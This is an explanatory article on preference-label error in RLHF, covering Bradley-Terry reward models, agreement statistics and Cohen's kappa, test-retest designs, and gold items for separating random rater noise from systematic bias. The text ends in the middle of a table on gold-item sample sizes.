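# Separating random noise from systematic bias in preference-label error

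## Preference labels and the two kinds of error in them

Developers train AI chatbots in part on comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two responses to it, then records which response is better. This record is called a preference label. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for steering a language model toward the answers people want, uses tens of thousands of these labels. The rater is now often an AI judge, a language model prompted to compare or score responses, instead of a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, puts the 2026 price of a human label at about a dollar or more and that of an AI label at under a cent.

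Many preference labels are wrong. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a public dataset of the AI company Anthropic. Someone had asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the rater passed over a paragraph of sensible advice for a response that read, in full, "That's a tough one." Perhaps the rater misclicked and would choose the advice on a second try, or perhaps the rater likes short replies and would make the same choice on every similar pair. Misclicks fall in both directions and largely cancel out over many labels, but errors from a preference for short replies add up. The label alone doesn't show which kind of error produced it, so separating the two takes extra data, extra assumptions or both.

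### From a choice to a reward model

Projects collect preference labels in different ways. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues hired labelers to compare two summaries of a Reddit post. Before seeing the post, the labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time and split each ranking into all the pairs it contained, between 6 and 36. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with an Anthropic model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one to continue with. The Anthropic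 researchers dropped every pair on which a worker had expressed only the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally.

To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each response a hidden strength p, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is A's share of the total:

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

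Writing each strength as p = e^r, where the score r can be any number, gives the form in everyday use:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points give 88%, and three points give 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

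A reward model is a language model with an extra output that produces one such score for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts it to make this loss small, on average, over all the labeled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response already scores far above the rejected one. It is large when the label contradicts the current scores, so a wrong label on a clear-cut pair can change the reward model a lot. Once the reward model is trained, developers train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly on it.

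Nothing in the formula refers to truth. The Anthropic researchers checked how often crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring reply at each size of score gap, and on helpfulness data the frequencies followed the curve closely. This check measures how well the scores predict raters' choices, so a reward model that reproduced the raters' habitual mistakes in the right proportion would also pass. The formula also treats raters as interchangeable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that it treats conflicting labels as noisy observations of one common truth.

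### Noise and bias, relative to a reference answer

An error in a preference label is a departure from the reference answer, which is the label that the people measuring error take as correct, such as an expert's verdict or the choice of a large majority. The right reference depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes labels that extend the designers' own judgment, labels that serve as evidence about some further question, and labels that carry the raters' own authority to decide. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were good by the researchers' standards, so a labeler who differed from the researchers' considered verdict had made an error. The Anthropic team mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, so it was not obviously an error for a crowdworker to differ from a researcher.

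Given a reference, label error has a simple structure. Let Δ be the true difference in quality between responses A and B, positive when A is better. The rater reacts to a perceived difference,

perceived difference = Δ + b + ε

and picks A when the sum is above zero.

The term ε is random noise, the part of label error that changes on re-labeling and is not predictable from the item or the rater, such as error from lapses of attention or misread sentences. The term b is systematic bias, the part that recurs in the same direction and is predictable from the item, the rater or the presentation. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, even though they had been instructed that lying isn't helpful. Impressive-looking links repeatedly gave responses an advantage that had nothing to do with their quality.

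If ε follows a logistic distribution, the probability of choosing A is σ(Δ + b), which is the Bradley-Terry model with the bias added to the score gap. A reward model fitted to a large number of such labels therefore estimates Δ + b and cannot subtract b. Noise mostly increases the amount of data needed, because the model cannot predict it, whereas predictable bias is learned as if it were quality.

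The size of b relative to Δ also matters. If a rater affected only by noise is right 82% of the time on a pair, the gap is about 1.5 points. A bias of half a point toward the worse response lowers that accuracy to 73%, and a majority of many raters would still pick the better response. A bias of three points lowers it to about 18%, so adding votes makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Preference labels can be systematically biased even when raters don't influence one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers what happens if stressful working conditions alter raters' judgments. Averaging reduces effects that are independent and centered on the stable preference, because they behave like extra noise. It does not remove a persistent shift in one direction, even if each rater's state is independent of the others'. The argument is mathematical,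 and whether stress shifts preference labels this way is untested, but the same logic applies to any shared bias.

Bias can also be specific to one rater. One person favors bulleted lists, another dislikes them, and in a large and varied pool the two roughly cancel. But at one stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, or about 4% each on average, which is enough for one person's quirk to show up in the data.

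Unstable labels can still contain systematic error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) took two datasets of human ratings and removed the raters whose answers were most inconsistent. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Noise centered on the right answer would have left the means roughly unchanged. The definition of random noise therefore needs both of its conditions, that the error varies and that it is unpredictable.

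### Disagreement that is not error

Two raters can differ without either being mistaken. Genuine disagreement is a stable difference between raters' values or tastes. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a brief answer and 40% always prefer a long one. The labels split 60 to 40, as they could if every rater slightly preferred the brief answer but chose inconsistently. Bradley-Terry assigns a gap of 0.41 points in both cases, though in the first case there is no common Δ to estimate. Fitting a single score to divided raters is then, as Halpern and colleagues argue, a way of aggregating preferences, and someone should choose the aggregation rule deliberately.

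Labelers disagree partly because they weigh merits differently. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.00% of the time on which response was more helpful and 66.53% of the time on safety. When they had to give one overall preference, agreement fell to 61.65%. Stiennon and colleagues give a similar example, in which workers compared two summaries of a post about wedding anxiety. One summary caught the gist but contained an inaccuracy, while the other was accurate but missed the point. Four workers chose the first and three chose the second, and we can't call the three mistaken without first deciding how much accuracy should count.

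The line between taste and bias is not sharp. Raters may read "helpful" as informative or as emotionally supportive, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who reads it in an unintended way can still be perfectly consistent. They treat this as a fault in the question that better instructions can fix. Preferences about style are harder to classify. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots, lists length and formatting among the influences on votes and acknowledges that it is difficult to separate style from what users really prefer. A liking for long answers is a taste if the reader values the detail, and a bias if the reader mistakes length for substance. The label is the same in both cases, so the classification depends on the choice of reference answer, which is as much a decision as a measurement.

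A near-tie is a pair whose responses are so close in quality that a forced choice carries little information. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user wants help planning an outdoor running routine, and both responses merely ask what kind. Here Δ is about zero, so whatever noise or bias is present decides the label. Near-ties can account for much of the apparent conflict between labels. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), a group of trained in-house annotators and a group of outside annotators each judged 209 pairs, with "same quality" as a permitted answer. The groups gave identical verdicts 70% of the time and preferred opposite responses only 4.5% of the time. In the remaining quarter of cases, one group saw a difference and the other saw none. Leaving out the "same" judgments raised the agreement rate by seven points, to 77%.

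### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters, because two people tossing coins over A and B agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each rater kept using the labels at the same overall rates but paid no attention to the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than that baseline. With two responses in shuffled order, each side wins about half the time, so p_e is 0.5 and 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.40.

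Correcting for chance agreement matters most when comparing tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, raters picked the best of four texts, so random guessing would produce only 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another in about 60% of cases, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). That gives a kappa of about 0.47, higher than the 0.40 for 70% agreement on a two-way choice. Researchers and hired labelers agreed on Reddit summaries 38% of the time, for a kappa near 0.17.

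When one answer dominates, raw agreement can be high while kappa is near zero. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of items in one check of the materials, but kappa was −0.010. Both had given the same answer almost every time, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, and the check did not show whether they could spot the exceptions. Shuffled preference pairs seldom have this problem. For them, kappa is close to 2p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement, so it adds no information. Both measures count an error that both raters make as agreement.

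### The rates that early projects reported

The label-quality figures that people still quote come from three projects between 2020 and 2022, and they do not all measure the same thing. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points) on one well-studied subset and 73% over the whole training corpus. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and researchers did so 73% of the time (±4 points). All these rates exclude comparisons where either party was indifferent.

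Researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two outputs of the same model, and on about 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed together. Some of that increase must come from correcting slips, but discussion can also persuade one person to adopt another's mistake, and the agreement rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

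The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data were selected using a screening test, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time on average. Later work often misdescribes this figure. Wang and colleagues, among others, cite it as agreement among crowdworkers, which the original work does not report.

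More recent agreement rates vary more widely, mostly by task. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time, barely above chance.

### Why one agreement rate cannot show the split

Suppose two raters are equally accurate, each right with probability a, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

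agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. For 70% agreement that is 0.816, so each rater is right about 81.6% of the time and wrong about 18.4% of the time. (A second solution, with both raters wrong 81.6% of the time, fits equally well, and only outside knowledge rules it out.)

The calculation depends on the independence assumption, which means that once the correct answer to a pair is fixed, one rater's mistake makes the other's no more likely. It also assumes that every pair is equally hard. If some feature, such as a fake link, instead leads both raters to choose the worse response on 15% of pairs, they will always agree on those pairs. With the remaining pairs labeled as before, overall agreement rises from 70% to 74.5%, even though each rater's error rate climbs from 18.4% to 30.6%. Anyone applying the formula to 74.5% would conclude that the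 raters were 85% accurate, when they are 69.4% accurate.

In a milder version, the feature leads raters to favor the wrong response, with the same 18.4% rate of random slips around that choice, and agreement stays exactly the same. The table compares these cases with two others that involve no error.

| What is happening | Agreement | One label wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips on every pair | 70% | 18.4% | 4.6% |
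| Same slips, with raters drawn to the wrong response on 15% of pairs | 70% | 27.9% | 18.2% |
| Same slips on 85% of pairs, all raters always wrong on 15% | 74.5% | 30.6% | 18.9% |
| Coin-toss choices on near-ties (60% of pairs), no slips elsewhere | 70% | none | none |
| Two equal camps with opposite tastes on 60% of pairs, no slips elsewhere | 70% | none | none |

Real data presumably mix all of these. A reported agreement rate of 70% limits how much independent noise there can be, since more noise would lower agreement, but it sets hardly any limit on bias.

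### What extra labels do

Collecting several labels for each pair and taking the majority is the obvious remedy, and against independent noise it works quickly. With an error rate e of 18.4%, three votes are wrong in 8.9% of cases. Five votes go wrong only when at least three raters err on the same pair, which has probability

10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵ ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6%. A bias that all five raters share on 15% of pairs does not move. Five raters choose the response with the fake link, five hundred would too, and the error on that part of the data stays at 15%. In the third row of the table the majority of five is therefore wrong on 18.9% of all pairs, and no number of further votes can bring the figure below 15%.

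Stiennon and colleagues tested this on a small set of comparisons with enough overlapping labels. Taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If errors were independent, the gain should have been slightly larger. Labelers who agree with one another 72% of the time would each be right about 83% of the time, and a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. That majority should agree with researchers of similar accuracy about 79% of the time. The two-point shortfall might reflect shared mistakes, a subset of unusually hard pairs, or just sampling error in the researchers' own agreement rate. The labelers' disagreements with each other therefore look largely like noise. But the test can't detect mistakes that labelers and researchers share, and the researchers had trained the labelers and kept those who agreed with them. Stiennon and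 colleagues went on to collect a single label for most pairs so that they could cover more of them.

A count of labels can also overstate the number of independent judgments. When one labeler ranks nine responses, the ranking yields 36 pairs, all of which reflect one reading on one occasion. The InstructGPT paper reports that these comparisons were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they were shuffled into the dataset as separate examples.

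The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Agreement rates cannot confirm this. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of responses that contain advertising, reports that eight AI judges agreed with one another on 69% to 73% of items, with ties allowed, which is close to the rate among OpenAI's labelers in 2020. If the rule holds, these similar rates come from opposite mixtures of noise and bias, and a majority vote would correct much of the error in human labels but little of the error in AI labels. The benchmark provides some evidence for this, since pooling the eight judges recovered human preferences less well than a single small model trained on human labels.

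## Labeling the same pair more than once

A single label doesn't show whether the rater would give it again or whether anyone else would agree. Researchers can show the pair to the same person again, which measures how much that person's choices vary. They can also show it to several people once each, which measures the same variation plus any lasting differences between people. Preference datasets rarely include repeats by the same person, so most of the evidence comes from several people labeling once. Researchers have interpreted their disagreement sometimes as noise and sometimes as differences in taste.

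### What each design can separate

Educational testing has a standard method for this problem. Generalizability theory splits the variation in a set of scores among its possible sources. For preference labels, it describes how strongly a rater favors response A, the one on the left, as a sum:

preference for A = overall average + item + rater + rater-by-item + occasion

The item term is the reaction to a pair that all raters share. The rater term is one person's tendency across all pairs, such as a habit of choosing the left-hand response or, where people give scores, general harshness. The rater-by-item term is a person's lasting reaction to a particular pair, such as a liking for the bulleted list in one response. The occasion term is whatever would change if the same person labeled the pair again, so it is the random noise.

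| Design | What it isolates | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | Nothing | Everything |
| One rater, several occasions | Occasion | Item, rater and rater-by-item |
| Several raters, one label each | Item and rater | Rater-by-item and occasion |
| Several raters, several occasions each | All four terms | Quality and shared bias, inside the item term |

The mixture in the third row is a familiar problem in other fields. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) combines the interaction of person, task and rater with the leftover error in one term. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has the same limitation because it has only one rating per combination of conditions.

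If n raters each label a pair k times, the error in their average has variance

(rater + rater-by-item) / n + occasion / (n × k)

where each name stands for the variance of that term. More raters shrink every part of this error, while more repeats from the same raters shrink only the occasion part. Shared bias doesn't appear in the formula, because it sits in the item term.

Two-way choices allow a simpler calculation. Let p be a rater's chance of choosing response A on a given pair. If raters don't remember their earlier answers, then

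test-retest agreement − agreement between raters = 2 × Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p across raters, averaged over pairs. In the earlier table, coin tosses on near-ties and two camps with opposite tastes both produced 70% agreement between raters. With coin tosses, each rater also matches their own earlier labels 70% of the time, and the difference is zero. With two camps, each rater repeats every label, and the difference is 30 points. A retest therefore distinguishes the two cases, though it doesn't help with a mistake that everyone repeats.

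In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts, such as a connection to child harm, explained 27.3% of the variance in ratings. Raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% in a model that let the traits interact. Li and colleagues conclude that disagreement is structured and not simply noise, and the trait effects support this for some of the disagreement. But each person rated each prompt only once, so we can't tell how much of the large unexplained variance comes from unmeasured values and how much from inattention.

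### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should use what they remember about a person, reports a direct retest of preference labels. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times (68.0%).

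That 68% is low, given that an AI model had screened the pairs for substantial differences and people were judging answers to their own questions. If every pair were equally hard, it would mean that people give their own usual answer 80% of the time. The true rate of reversals may be lower, because participants could also answer "about the same", and a move from a preference to that answer appears to count as a failure to repeat. With only 75 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way even if all of them were independent.

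Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". Random noise should produce this pattern, since a small lapse can reverse a weak preference more easily than a strong one. But with 46 strong and 29 weak choices, the 15-point gap could easily be due to chance. Only one participant judged each pair, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement between people this instability would explain.

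People can be more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable, but different annotators' ratings of overall similarity had a correlation of only 0.467. This suggests lasting differences between raters, although they were judging similarity rather than preference.

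### Asking several people once

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports a large example of the several-rater design. Three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa ranged from 0.503 on law and regulation to 0.348 on the arts, which could mean that tastes differ more in the arts or that the comparisons are harder.

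The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on the labels. Its own model reached 65.68%, and it attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But 71.4% is the rate of agreement between raters, and a model can exceed it. If each expert independently gave the right answer 83% of the time, two experts would agree about 71% of the time, while a model that was always right would match a single expert's label 83% of the time. More generally, always choosing the more popular response matches one rater's label at least as often as a second rater does. The model therefore probably has more room to improve than the 71.4% figure suggests.

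Averages over many raters can be almost perfectly reproducible even when individuals often disagree. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly divided its human labels into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The estimates had a reliability of 0.966 without advertising labels on the responses and 0.975 with them. The averages therefore contained little random noise, but a bias shared by the raters would have appeared in both halves without lowering the reliability.

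In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) read disputed pairs to find out why raters disagree. They obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each labeled by three to five raters who scored the two responses separately from 1 to 5. Leaving aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, raters favored opposite responses on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then assigned causes to samples of these disputed pairs, allowing several causes for each.

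| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Refusals were another frequent cause of disagreement in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not annotator error. This is plausible given the table, but not established. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses, and their judgments agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). They examined only disputed pairs, and differences in length may be just as common among pairs that raters agree on. A rater who barely read the responses could also cause a disagreement on a pair where one response happened to be longer.

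Strong preferences in opposite directions are better evidence of lasting differences between raters. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who considered it significantly better. Random choices between nearly equal responses would seldom produce such a conflict. Still, people in the memory study failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences, so some of these conflicts might disappear if the same raters labeled the pairs again.

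Forced choices can also make people seem to disagree when several responses are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Malaysian participants to accept or reject each of three responses, with three participants judging each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more participants. Chua and colleagues see this as consensus that picking a single winner would hide. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. So although people often accept more than one response, the result doesn't show that they agree about which ones.

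### Changing the question as well as the rater

Disagreement may also depend on how researchers ask for a preference. To test this, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with two students assigned to each pair. Each student labeled the same material twice, once by scoring each response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the responses or selecting "no preference." The students did the two tasks at different times and in different orders.

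Two students choosing between the same responses agreed 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. A student's choice matched the preference implied by that student's own scores 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Changing the format and the occasion therefore altered labels nearly as much as changing the person.

Dsouza and Kovatchev argue that scores and choices may measure different things. The study can't separate that explanation from ordinary noise, because no student did the same task twice. The same problem affects their other main finding, that few pairs caused severe disagreement in both formats. The overlap was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets and chance would give a little over 0.1. If some pairs were inherently ambiguous, the overlap should be large. But with two students per pair, one careless answer can create or hide a severe disagreement, so noise alone would keep the overlap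 small. Having some students repeat each format would have distinguished between these explanations.

### AlpacaFarm's estimates of variance and bias

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tried to measure noise and bias on a common scale. They were building a cheap simulator of human feedback, in which AI models stand in for crowdworkers, and wanted the simulated labels to have realistic errors. Sixteen crowdworkers supplied the human labels. The two measures work as follows:

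- Variance is the share of pairs on which one label differs from the majority of three other labels from the same source.
- Bias is the share of pairs on which the majority of four AI labels differs from the majority of four human labels.

Human variance was about 0.35. Variance was only 0.1 for a single GPT-4 annotator and 0.26 for a pool of 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts. To imitate human inconsistency during training, Dubois and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the pool's labels at random, which raised its variance to 0.43. Bias was 0.33 for one of the best GPT-4 annotators, 0.38 for the pool and 0.35 for the pool with flipped labels. Random flips can't bring labels closer to human judgment, so the drop from 0.38 to 0.35 gives an idea of the sampling error in these figures.

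These numbers fit the common view that human labels are noisy and AI labels biased, but the variance scores for humans and GPT-4 measure different things. GPT-4's score measures how often one annotator departs from its own usual answer, while the human score compares different people and so includes lasting differences in taste. A person who gave their own usual answer 80% of the time, as the memory study's retest suggests, would score about 0.26 against their own repeated labels. That is still well above 0.1, but the gap is smaller than in the published comparison.

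Human bias is zero by definition, because the human majority serves as the reference answer. This hides any error that most of the crowdworkers share. The crowdworkers preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the response containing a list 69% of the time, compared with 64% and 63% for the simulated annotators. If length or formatting misled both groups, their agreement would make the AI annotators look less biased. The selection of crowdworkers may also have reduced the measured gap. Dubois and colleagues removed one person partway through because that person agreed with GPT-4 only around 50% of the time.

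Noise in the reference answer pushes the bias estimate in the opposite direction. A majority of a few noisy labels is often wrong, in the sense that it differs from the answer most people would give if many more were asked. That answer is called the mode. A held-out crowdworker matched the majority of three others 66% of the time. It is tempting to read this as the rate at which one person gives the modal answer, in which case a majority of three would match the mode about 73% of the time:

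0.66³ + 3 × 0.66² × 0.34 ≈ 0.73

But the 66% is agreement with a majority that is sometimes wrong. If errors are independent and all pairs are equally hard, 66% agreement implies that individual labels match the mode about 74% of the time, and a majority of three matches it about 83% of the time. A majority of four does no better than a majority of three if ties are settled by a coin toss.

Under these assumptions, an AI annotator that always gave the modal human answer would still get a bias score of 0.17. The reported scores of 0.33 to 0.38 would mean that the AI annotators truly departed from the mode on roughly 24% to 32% of pairs. These percentages are approximate because pairs differ in difficulty and some have no clear mode. They suggest that a substantial part of the measured bias is noise in the human reference, but that AI and human choices do differ.

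### Inconsistent ratings and harm judgments

Ghafouri and colleagues reported that removing inconsistent raters shifts harm judgments in one direction. Their three analyses measured different things, using data from PluriHarms and from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot responses.

In PRISM, the researchers looked for people who had rated nearly identical material more than once, and found 136 cases in which the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Only 65 of these involved identical responses, and in 44 of those the prompt and model were also the same. One person had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, 14 a preference made up on the spot, and four confusion about the task. The last case seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion.

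The researchers selected all 44 cases because they were inconsistent. They did not count identical repeats that received similar scores, so the 57% share of "non-attitudes" describes the inconsistent cases and not PRISM ratings in general. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, which is why they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

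PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the second analysis used prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. The individual pairs are more informative than this total:

| Subject of the two prompts | Differed by over 30 points | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Executives at Goldman Sachs | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
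| Security research on an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding reactor safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Large individual differences were about equally common for the security and reactor prompts. They canceled out for the security prompts, as random noise would, but mostly went in the same direction for the reactor prompts and moved the average by 15 points. The shift is a systematic effect of wording. It could be a bias, or raters may have thought that "ignoring alarms" described a worse request.

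The third analysis, which produced the 13.2-point and 18.6% figures mentioned earlier, measured inconsistency without repeated or reworded prompts. For each person, it divided the variation in ratings across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the variation expected in random sets of the same person's ratings. The half of raters with lower ratios gave average harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average rating was −0.65.

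The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. The paper's abstract instead describes the 13.2 points as a shift caused by filtering out inconsistent raters. The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity and a careful rater should score them differently.

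The limits of the scale could produce the directional result even if every rater were perfectly consistent. For example, ten prompts could have severities of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, with the five most severe sharing a theme. A lenient rater reports these numbers exactly, and a strict rater adds 30 to each, up to a maximum of 100. Each would repeat their own ratings if asked again. The lenient rater has an average of 55 and a ratio of 0.27. The strict rater has an average of 79 and a ratio of 0.04, because four of the five severe prompts are rated 100. The strict rater looks more consistent only because of the scale's upper limit. On mild themes, the lower limit would make lenient raters look more consistent instead.

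Random noise can also contribute to the gap. Random answers average 50, so a person who answers at random a fifth of the time will average 78 on a prompt that deserves an 85. This would make noisy raters seem more permissive about severe prompts. But to create a 13-point gap, the less consistent half would have to answer at random on an extra 38% of prompts, even if every prompt deserved an 85. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, while stable differences in strictness, combined with the limit at the top of the scale, could explain much of it. Having people rate the same prompts repeatedly would help tell these explanations apart.

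The finding that 18.6% of harm verdicts flip needs similar care. The researchers drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of the more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels of the less consistent raters reversed it on 11. The published figure appears to add these two sets of reversals together. Filtering would keep only the more consistent raters, which changed about 11% of verdicts. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen mostly borderline prompts, on which small panels will often disagree by chance. The analysis includes no comparison with randomly chosen halves of the raters.

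### How many repeats a project needs

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest measuring consistency by repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, five people label 2,000 items each at 50 cents a label, and 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

Twenty repeats are too few to judge an individual with much confidence. If a project kept everyone who repeated at least 13 of 20 choices, it would keep about 13% of people who chose at random and reject about 10% of people whose true test-retest agreement was 75%. The 500 repeats together would estimate average agreement to within about four points, which is precise enough to compare with agreement between raters, provided several people label the repeated pairs.

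## Test items with known answers

Repeated labels can't expose a mistake that a rater makes every time, but gold items can. A gold item is a pair of responses with a trusted reference answer. Projects mix gold items in with ordinary pairs so that raters don't know when they are being tested. A rater who always falls for fake links, for example, will be wrong on every gold item where the worse response contains one.

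### Making and scoring gold items

Reference answers usually come from experts or from pairs on which several careful people agree. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using preference pairs whose better response is highly certain. Programmatic gold produces test items by altering material that already has correct labels. For example, a project could copy a correct answer, add a factual error to the copy and ask raters to compare the two.

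A common rule of thumb, repeated in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), is that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels a rater gives, so someone who labels 2,500 pairs would get 50. The rule comes from *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), in which Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied estimates of continuous quantities such as prices. They wanted to improve the crowd's combined estimate, which can take fewer test items than measuring one person's bias.

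Suppose a rater gets 40 of 50 gold items right. Sorting the answers by which response was correct gives the rater's confusion matrix:

| Better response | Rater chose left | Rater chose right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 23 | 2 | 92% |
| Right | 8 | 17 | 68% |

Eight of the ten mistakes favor the left-hand response. A rater with no such tendency would make errors at least this lopsided about 7% of the time, so the table is only weak evidence of position bias. The better response is on the left half the time, which is consistent with evidence cited in the survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) that a uniform distribution of gold questions works best. Sorting the same 50 answers by whether the longer or the shorter response was better gives a confusion matrix for length. Other methods estimate such tables without known answers, but they need stronger assumptions.

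One pass over the gold items can't separate noise from bias. A rater who slips at random on 20% of items and a rater who always misjudges the same 20% both score 80%. Showing each rater the items twice distinguishes the two. The first rater will repeat 68% of the labels and get only 4% of items wrong both times, while the second will repeat every label and get 20% wrong both times. Results between these suggest a mixture of noise and bias, or random slips that are more common on harder items.

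### How many gold items it takes to detect a bias

The estimated accuracy in the example is 80%, but 50 items leave a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed accuracy, n is the number of items and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 40 correct out of 50 it runs from 67% to 89%. The rater may be wrong on a third of similar pairs or on a ninth of them.

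Detecting a bias that affects only one kind of pair takes more items, because it means comparing two accuracies. Suppose a rater is right 85% of the time when the longer response is better, and less often when the longer response is worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a project needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

gold items of each kind, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies.

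| Accuracy when the longer response is worse | Gold items needed of each kind |
|---|---|
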